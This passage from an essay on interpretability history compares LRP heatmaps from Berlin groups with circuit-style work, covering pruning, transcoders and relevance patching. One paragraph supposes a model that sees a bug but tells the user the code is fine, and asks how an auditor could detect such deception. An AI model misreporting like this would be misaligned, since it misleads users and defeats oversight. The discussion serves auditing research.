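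The correction result is weaker. Hatefi and colleagues report the change in toxicity on the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons, so it's unclear how well the repair works on new prompts. Predicting ordinary text is also a lenient test of whether a model has been damaged. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step lost most of this ability after attribution-guided pruning, although their predictions of ordinary text hardly got worse. The effects of single neurons also cancelled each other out, so it was impossible to trace reasoning to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons.

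Later in 2025, *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues) moved closer to Olah's original goal of reading a network's weights. It used transcoders, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do. One of its two methods looks for words that the weights connect unusually strongly to a feature, then runs each word through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words, the resulting descriptions were as good as or better than those from existing methods. For features that depend on context, weights alone could mislead, so the second method traces which earlier words and attention heads activated the feature. The Berlin groups had never needed to study weights this way to produce heatmaps.

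None of these papers examines deception. Toxicity and repetition are visible in the text, so researchers can collect examples and compare the relevances. Deception is harder to study because a deceptive answer may look good. Suppose a model has recognised a bug in a program but tells the user that the program is fine. A heatmap for the word "fine" might highlight the faulty line, but it could look the same if the model had misunderstood the line. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor needs to know whether the model internally represented the line as a bug. LRP could help by showing which internal features led to "fine", provided somebody had already identified a feature for bugs.

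Image classifiers gave the Berlin groups little reason to study deception, because a classifier doesn't output one thing while representing another. Nobody has shown that LRP would have caught a deceptive model that other methods missed, so the loss to these groups is a conjecture, as is the loss to safety researchers, who might have used grouped relevances to find a hidden objective.

### Whether separation did any good

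When two groups that don't read each other reach the same result, it is less likely to come from one group's assumptions. The best candidate for such a result is the decision, made by both groups, to hold attention weights and normalisation constant. But this meant that neither group's method showed why a head attends to a word, so their agreement does not show that the simplification is harmless.

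Corroboration also requires somebody to notice the agreement, and for years hardly anyone compared the two literatures. Deliberate replication works better, because two groups unaware of each other's work would seldom produce results that are easy to compare. Arora and colleagues could match their groups of neurons to Anthropic's groups of features because they had chosen the same question about the capital of Texas.

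A better argument for separation is that it protected unfashionable work. Around 2020, many safety researchers thought heatmaps were discredited. A doctoral student in Berlin who spent a lot of time with those researchers might well have given up on propagation rules, and the rule for layer normalisation that made relevance patching possible might not have existed in 2022. Separation also protected the other side. Olah's colleagues at Google Brain were sceptical of interpretability in general, and reverse-engineering single neurons by hand would have been hard to defend to reviewers who expected benchmarks.

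Either side could have read the other's papers and still kept this freedom to pursue its own programme, because the Berlin groups had public money and secure professorships, and the Circuits researchers had company salaries. Fashion does influence researchers, but mostly through jobs, grants and supervisors, and much less through what they read.

Compared with these benefits, the harm from duplicated work was probably modest. Freezing a quantity takes a few lines of code, so inventing it twice wasted little effort. Some duplication would have happened anyway, since two teams developed relevance patching at the same time in 2025, when both were already reading both literatures. The delays did more harm, especially the three years before relevance patching. After Ali and colleagues published their rules in 2022, the research no longer needed protection from outside contact.
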